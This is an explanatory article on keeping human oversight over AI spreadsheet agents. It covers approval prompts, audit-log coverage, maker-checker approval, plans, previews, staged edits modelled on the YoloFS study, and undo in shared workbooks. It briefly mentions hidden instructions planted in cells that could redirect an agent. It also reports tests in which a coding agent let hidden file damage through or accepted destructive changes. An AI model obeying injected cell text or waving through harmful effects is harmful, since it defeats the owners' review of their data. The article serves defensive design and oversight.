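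PromptArmor advises companies to prohibit "Don't ask again" for write actions, which keeps approval prompts active in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. It lists this as a policy without naming a setting that would enforce it, so the rule may depend on employees remembering it. Anthropic offers a more direct control. According to PromptArmor's *Configure Claude for your organization*, administrators can decide whether Cowork users may turn on a mode called "Act without asking".

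Enterprise customers using Claude's Office add-ins can stop Claude from working with files that carry certain sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential". According to Anthropic, companies that run the add-ins through their own cloud provider can switch off individual features, such as web search, for everyone, for certain users or only in labelled files. Organisation owners can also stop Claude from working across Office apps, so a conversation begun in a workbook could not continue in the user's inbox. A finance team could use these controls to keep agents out of its board forecast while allowing them in working copies.

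These settings need checking after updates. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, reports that scheduled prompts are moving from one policy setting to another. A company that restricted the feature through the old setting has to review its policies, or its employees may be able to schedule tasks again.

### Do the agent's edits appear in the logs?

Audit logs matter most when nobody saw the edit happen, but their coverage has been patchy. Pluto Security found that neither Microsoft's audit logs nor Anthropic's recorded activity in the Claude add-ins. Microsoft's logs lacked it because the traffic went straight to Anthropic. Enterprise customers can now retrieve records of Claude for Excel sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, but the sessions still don't appear in the Enterprise audit logs.

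Companies can get a fuller record by sending the add-in's activity data to a collector they run themselves. According to Anthropic, this data includes the user's prompts, the documents involved, and what Claude passed to each tool and got back. A write to B2 should be traceable. But the software cuts off long entries, which could lose the end of a script. Each user's browser sends the data, so a misconfigured collector receives nothing. The log also contains confidential content, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the workbook.

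Claude can also keep a "Claude Log" tab in the workbook. The tab is useful for colleagues, but it shouldn't count as an audit log, because the agent writes it and anyone who can edit the file can probably change it.

OpenAI makes prompts and responses from ChatGPT's spreadsheet products available through its compliance interface. Microsoft records Cowork interactions in Purview, its compliance system. Neither company promises that these records will list the changed cells. An auditor may find that someone asked for an updated growth rate and still need the file's version history to learn the old rate. Excel's change history shows who made changes and when, but if Copilot's edits appear there under the user's name, it won't show whether the agent or the user entered the new rate.

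When an agent makes an edit under a standing permission, the log also needs to record which permission allowed it, who gave that permission and when. If the $3.60m in B5 turns out to be wrong, the company can then withdraw "always allow edits" and find everything else the agent changed under it.

### Who should approve

So far, the person at the keyboard has answered the prompt. That person may not own the file or be accountable for its figures. In the sample workbook, an analyst might ask for the new growth rate, a colleague in another team might own the workbook, and the finance director might have to defend the profit forecast to the bank.

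Finance departments have long separated the maker of a change from its checker. For example, one person enters a payment and another releases it, so neither can complete it alone. When an agent edits on an analyst's behalf, the analyst is still the maker. Their click on "Allow" confirms that the agent did what they meant, but it isn't an independent check, because the same person chose the task and approved the result.

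Microsoft sets a similar limit on Cowork, which it says isn't intended for financial transactions that bypass approval processes. In the release log's finance example, Cowork compares a customer's contract with past deals and company policy, then sends its report to finance, legal and compliance leads. These leads, not the requester, approve the report before anyone countersigns.

Not every edit needs a second person. The approver should be whoever has the knowledge that the decision requires:

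| Edit | Who should approve | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a working assumption | The user | They know what they asked for |
| Deleting a sheet or changing its layout | The file's owner | They know who else relies on it |
| Changing a figure that goes to the bank or board | The user, then the finance director | One checks the intention, the other the figure |
| Sending data to a new outside address | Whoever is responsible for the data | The user may not know who may see it |

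The extra approval is slow, so companies should reserve it for figures that leave the team. An analyst who tries six growth rates needs the finance director's approval only for the one that ends up in the board paper. In a company too small for two people to share the work, an outside accountant could review the log each month. This catches errors later, but the reviewer is still someone who didn't make them.

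For the nightly refresh, the maker is the person who scheduled the task, even though they aren't present when it runs. The finance director can't check each night's figure but can approve the limits once, including the one-point cap on the growth rate. The maker shouldn't be able to widen those limits alone. If the median moves by two points, the agent should keep the old rate and ask the finance director in the morning.

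## Previews, staged edits and undo in shared files

A user can keep control of a workbook without approving every write. They can agree to a plan before the agent starts, check a preview of its changes, let it work on a separate copy, or let it edit the real file and undo whatever they dislike. All of these take less attention than a prompt for each edit, but each lets some errors through.

### Agreeing to a plan

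Copilot's plan mode, which Microsoft announced in April 2026, outlines the steps of a task before anything in the workbook changes. The user can see which data and tools Copilot may use and adjust the plan, and Copilot makes the edits once the user confirms it. Microsoft describes this step only for plan mode, which the user has to select, although Mint's *AI Tool of the Week* said in July that Copilot now proposes a plan before it "touches a single formula".

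When Gemini builds or edits a whole spreadsheet, it presents a plan with an outline of the template, according to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*. It may ask clarifying questions first. The user can add or clear the sources Gemini draws on, or press stop and ask for a new plan.

A plan is short and in ordinary language, which makes it a good place to catch a misunderstanding. But the agent writes the formulas later. Suppose the plan for the sample workbook is to find the median growth rate in Benchmarks, update the growth assumption in Revenue and add a chart. The agent could carry out the second step in at least three ways:

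| What the agent puts in B2 | Value today | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| The number 8% | 8% | Stays at 8% until someone changes it |
| A formula for the median of the rates in Benchmarks | 8% | Changes whenever Benchmarks changes |
| An outbound formula that fetches the median from the trade website | 8% | Changes with the website, and contacts it on each calculation |

All three fit the plan and display the same number, so approving the plan doesn't rule out any of them. But a user who needs a fixed assumption for the bank would reject the second, and the gate should block the third. The agent may also read more cells after the user approves the plan, and hidden instructions in those cells could change what it does next.

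A sensible plan can still produce a wrong result. Google reports that Gemini, working autonomously, succeeded on 70.48% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test on complex real-world spreadsheets. The figure doesn't separate bad plans from bad execution, but Gemini failed nearly three tasks in ten, so a user who has read only the plan still has to check the workbook.

Software could make a plan more useful by turning it into limits that the tool layer enforces. For this task, the agent would be allowed only to read Benchmarks, write one number to B2 and add one chart. If it tried to put a formula in B2, the gate would require the user's approval, because the user had agreed to a number. Neither Microsoft nor Google documents such limits, so it is safer for customers to assume that an approved plan leaves the agent free to choose the formulas.

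### Excel's previews from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft has changed more than once whether Copilot waits for approval before it edits a workbook. Until mid-2024, Copilot changed table data directly when a user asked it to. *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (2024), cloudscout.one's copy of a Microsoft product roadmap entry, reports the first change, which made Copilot describe its planned edits and show an "Apply" button. The user could refine the request before clicking it. Microsoft listed the feature as launched on 6 August 2024.

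In 2025, Microsoft added an outline around the table or range that Copilot was working with, to help users stay oriented in large workbooks. Users could therefore notice if Copilot was analysing the wrong table. But Office Watch complained in *Copilot chooses Excel data a bit smarter* that the outline disappeared as soon as Copilot finished, leaving only a cell reference in the reply.

By April 2026 Copilot was editing directly again, temporarily highlighting the cells it changed. Chris Menard Training's Excel walkthrough *Excel Copilot Got 3 Updates* (2026) describes a purple highlight that appeared over the cells just before Copilot changed them. The walkthrough shows no button for approving the change, so a user would presumably have had to press Stop in time to prevent it. Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* shows a green "Done" button,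 but the button appears with a list headed "Changes Applied", after Copilot has edited the sheet.

On 2 September 2026, the Argentine news site Infobae reported that Copilot shows the cells it intends to change and waits for the user to approve the operation or ask for a different one. That would restore the 2024 approval gate with a better preview.

Microsoft's announcements and help pages don't confirm the report. Microsoft's September list of new Excel features, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't include a cell preview. Microsoft's help page still says users can watch Copilot make changes live. Infobae also wrote that family plans don't include these features, but Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says Family subscriptions with AI credits qualify. Infobae may have been describing the purple highlight. A company shouldn't rely on a preview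 that waits for approval until it has seen one in its own copy of Excel.

### Where an edit falls and what it does

A highlighted range shows where a change falls but not what it does. In the trainer's example, Copilot added a column for the difference between invoice and cost as a percentage of the invoice, and was to colour a row yellow if the figure was 16% or more. Suppose it had divided by the cost instead. An invoice of $118 and a cost of $100 would then give 18% rather than the correct 15.3%, and the row would wrongly turn yellow. The purple highlight would look the same with either formula.

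The highlight may also miss the most important cells. If it covers only the cells Copilot writes to, a change to the growth rate would highlight B2 but not the resulting change to the profit in B6. The user also has to be watching to see the highlight. In November, Microsoft introduced background tasks for Excel on the iPhone, which let Copilot keep working in the cloud after the user has put the phone away. Excel notifies the user when the task is done, which is too late for a temporary highlight to help.

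Gemini's preview card, launched in August 2025, gives the user more control. According to Neowin's *You can now add dropdowns, pivot tables, and more by prompting Gemini*, Gemini shows the proposed edit in a card and makes it only after the user clicks "Apply". The user can adjust the settings or undo the edit afterwards. At launch, each of these edits applied to a single table range, which kept the cards fairly easy to check.

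Two months later, Google (2025) let Gemini carry out several actions from one prompt. In one example, Gemini deletes the rows for inactive sales reps, highlights the top performers and adds a column for notes. Google says the card contains "details of the proposed action" but doesn't specify whether those include the affected rows. A card that only repeated "delete rows for inactive reps" wouldn't show which rows Gemini had classified as inactive. The user needs to see the names before clicking "Apply" in case they include, for example, a rep on parental leave.

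A preview with an "Apply" button is still an approval gate. It prompts the user less often only because one click covers a whole request instead of a single tool call.

### Why tracked changes are harder in a spreadsheet

Tracked changes in word processors are a form of preview, showing an edit beside the original text until someone accepts or rejects it. According to Thurrott's *Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive Get Major Gemini Updates*, Gemini uses this approach in Google Docs, where it suggests edits that the user can review and accept. A reader can usually judge a reworded sentence by comparing it with the old one, and rejecting it leaves the other sentences unchanged.

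Cells depend on each other in a way that sentences mostly don't. Suppose the agent suggests raising the growth rate to 8% and next year's costs to $4.05m, because faster growth will need more staff. The profit depends on which suggestions the user accepts:

| Accepted | Next year's profit |
|---|---|
| Neither | $0.30m |
| Growth rate only | $0.42m |
| Costs only | $0.15m |
| Both | $0.27m |

If a user accepts the suggested growth rate but postpones a decision on the suggested costs, the spreadsheet shows a forecast that nobody proposed. While suggestions are pending, the spreadsheet also has to calculate B6 from either the old values or the new ones. Ten pending suggestions, each of which can be accepted or rejected, could produce up to 1,024 different results, too many to show. The software should therefore let the agent group related edits so that the user accepts or rejects them together,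 and show the result for that group.

Letting users approve edits individually works better when the edits don't affect one another. Copilot's data-cleaning tool, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, looks for problems such as extra spaces and inconsistent dates, then lets the user select which fixes to apply. Removing an extra space from a company's name rarely changes whether another fix is right, but removing a duplicate row can change a total, so the tool should show row removals separately.

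### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

A staged edit is a change that the software keeps separate from the real document until someone accepts it. The most thoroughly tested example for agents is YoloFS, a filesystem for coding agents presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference).

When the agent runs a command that changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the real file unchanged. It shows the agent a combined view that includes the change, so the agent can continue with the task. If the agent deletes a file, the file disappears from this view but stays on the disk.

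After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect what went wrong.

At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them; the agent cannot do either. This way, the user answers one question about the combined effect of the commands instead of a series of questions about individual commands.

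Staging can't undo a read, because the agent has already seen the contents. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before sensitive reads, such as a build script opening the user's private key. It blocks the read until the user answers, and denies it if nobody answers in time. The user can also set a lasting rule for that file, which applies no matter which command tries to open it.

The researchers tested staging on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. In the remaining task, it took the program apart, found the problem and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it.

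In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The real files were safe only until the user pressed commit. The study didn't test whether users would have noticed what the agent had missed. The projects had just 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot, and all 11 tests used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

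The researchers then ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, to see how often each tool interrupted the user:

| Tool | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot's coding tool | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini's coding tool | 75% | 2.2 |

Across all the tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions from about 100 to about 45. It never asked for approval for files inside the project, and it asked about once for each task that went outside the project. Codex interrupted just as rarely because it ran commands in a sandbox and asked only when a command needed to leave the sandbox. But on the tasks with hidden damage, Codex's approval request showed the command without its effects.

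The interruption count excludes the final review. Each routine task was a single operation, so a user who reviewed and committed changes after each task could face up to 1.4 interruptions per task, more than with Claude Code alone. Staging saves attention when one review covers a long series of edits, but that review is longer and harder to do well.

### What a staged workbook would need

A spreadsheet agent could work the same way, writing each edit to a staged copy and letting the user decide what reaches the live file. The copy has to recalculate, so that if the agent writes 8% into B2, the staged B6 shows a profit of $0.42m while colleagues still see $0.30m in the live workbook. After each write, the software should give the agent a list of the changed results. An agent that deleted rows from Benchmarks while tidying up might then see a new error in Revenue and restore the rows.

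Recalculating the staged copy would also run any formula that contacts an outside address, so the copy has to hold those requests back. A cell with a held request could show "waiting for approval" and pass that status to every cell that depends on it. If the agent needs the live data to continue, the software should prompt the user at that point, as YoloFS does for a sensitive read. The copy also must not trigger automations, such as one that emails the forecast whenever it changes.

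Colleagues may also edit the live file while the agent works on a staged copy. YoloFS commits a changed file by replacing it with the staged version, which for a whole workbook would erase everything colleagues had entered since the agent started. The software needs to stage individual cells and compare each cell's value when the agent started, its live value and the agent's value. It can apply the agent's edit if the live value hasn't changed, but should ask which value to keep if a colleague has changed the same cell. It also has to keep track of cells that move when rows are inserted or deleted.

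Two edits can conflict even if they change different cells. If a colleague raised this year's revenue to $4.20m during the review, the software would detect no conflict in B2, but committing the 8% would produce a profit of $0.64m instead of $0.42m. A commit therefore needs the same last-minute recalculation as an approval prompt.

Excel users can approximate staging by letting the agent work in a duplicate file or, as Microsoft suggests, by turning AutoSave off. Copilot has supported working with AutoSave off since July 2026. Both methods leave users with one large decision at the end and no snapshot after each step, and neither holds back outside requests. A duplicate also goes out of date as soon as a colleague edits the original.

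### When undo is better than asking

When the user can easily reverse an edit, undo has a strong advantage over a prompt because it takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong, rather than on every edit. Users can also judge the finished result instead of a description of it, and they don't get into the habit of clicking "Allow".

Comparing the two takes the one-action test, p × q × L > c, and two more quantities. Let n be the chance that the user notices the error afterwards, while they can still reverse it, and r the cost of reversing it. The expected cost of asking is

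c + p × (1 − q) × L

and the expected cost of letting the edit through and relying on undo is

p × [n × r + (1 − n) × L]

Undo is therefore cheaper when

p × [(q − n) × L + n × r] < c

If people are as likely to notice the error afterwards as in the prompt, the first term disappears and the comparison comes down to the cost of reversing. The figures below are illustrative, with times in seconds:

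| Edit | p | q | n | L | r | Left side | c | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting headings | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 | Undo |
| One input in a private file | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 600 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Undo |
| The same input in a shared forecast | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 38 | 5 | Ask |
| Overwriting 400 inputs | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7,200 | 60 | 108 | 20 | Ask |

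The 400 inputs need an approval prompt because people rarely notice an error in them later, even though reversing it might take only a minute. The shared forecast needs one because reversing the edit could take half an hour of other people's time.

If approval fatigue lowers q to 0.05 for the 400 inputs, the left side becomes negative, so relying on undo would be better even if prompts took no time. Because both methods would then miss at least 90% of the errors, better evidence in the prompt or a clear summary after the edit would help more than choosing between them.

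### Undo in a shared forecast

Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Owen, have the sample workbook open. Ruth asks the agent to update the growth rate, but it takes the median of the wrong column and enters 8% instead of 6%.

| Time | Event | Profit shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent changes growth from 5% to 8% | $0.42m |
| 10:10 | Owen sees the faster growth and plans a part-time hire, raising costs from $3.90m to $3.94m | $0.38m |
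| 10:15 | Owen corrects this year's revenue from $4.00m to $4.20m | $0.60m |
| 10:20 | An automation emails the forecast to the sales managers, and Owen copies it into a board presentation | $0.60m |
| 10:30 | Ruth notices the mistake | $0.60m |

Ruth has several ways to repair the workbook:

| Repair | Profit afterwards | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the version from before 10:00 | $0.30m | Both of Owen's edits are gone |
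| Put 5% back in B2 | $0.47m | The growth rate is still wrong, and so may be the hire |
| Enter 6% in B2 | $0.51m | Owen planned the hire for 8% growth |
| Enter 6% and ask Owen, who cancels the hire | $0.55m | None in the workbook |

Restoring the old version is the simplest repair, but it throws away Owen's correction to this year's revenue, which had nothing to do with the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that rolling an entire filesystem back to an earlier state can likewise discard a user's unrelated changes.

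Reversing only the agent's edit is better, but it still leaves the hire in the costs. No formula connects Owen's decision to the growth rate, so the software can't detect that one led to the other. It can list the edits people made after the agent's change so Ruth can ask about them.

None of these repairs changes the email or the board presentation, which both still show $0.60m. An automation could also have done something harder to reverse, such as ordering stock. Undo would have worked much better at 10:01, before anyone had used the figure.

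In Google Sheets, the button to undo Gemini's last action is available only until the user makes further changes, so Ruth could lose it by fixing a typo. Microsoft's change-history tool for Copilot, announced in August 2026, can help undo specific edits. For restoring several changes at once, however, Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* directs users to Version History, which would bring back the problem with Owen's work.

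### Errors that nobody notices

Undo only helps once someone notices a mistake. In the file-misuse reports where the researchers could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, and the rest noticed later or not at all. The true share who didn't notice immediately is probably higher, because people can't report a problem they never notice.

Excel's Changes pane can help people find such errors. It includes each cell's previous value and goes back up to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*. *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), a forum copy of Microsoft's monthly post, says the company was making Copilot's updates more visible there. Users can also ask Copilot which changes it has made to a workbook. The history is incomplete, though, because Excel doesn't track every feature and some unsupported versions leave no record.

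Copilot's change-history tool summarizes edits that have already taken effect and doesn't hold any of them for approval, so it only partly resembles Revisions in Word, the feature Windows Latest (2026) compares it to. A model generates the summary, so someone investigating an error should check it against the Changes pane.

In November, Microsoft began testing summary cards that group Copilot's edits in that pane, which makes a long series of changes quicker to review. The cards would be more useful if each had a button that reversed all the edits from one request without changing colleagues' work. Before reversing them, the software should list the cells others have edited since, the automations that have run and the people who have opened the file. In Ruth's case, the list would include Owen's hire and the email to the sales managers. It couldn't include the figure Owen copied into the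 presentation, so she would still have to tell him.
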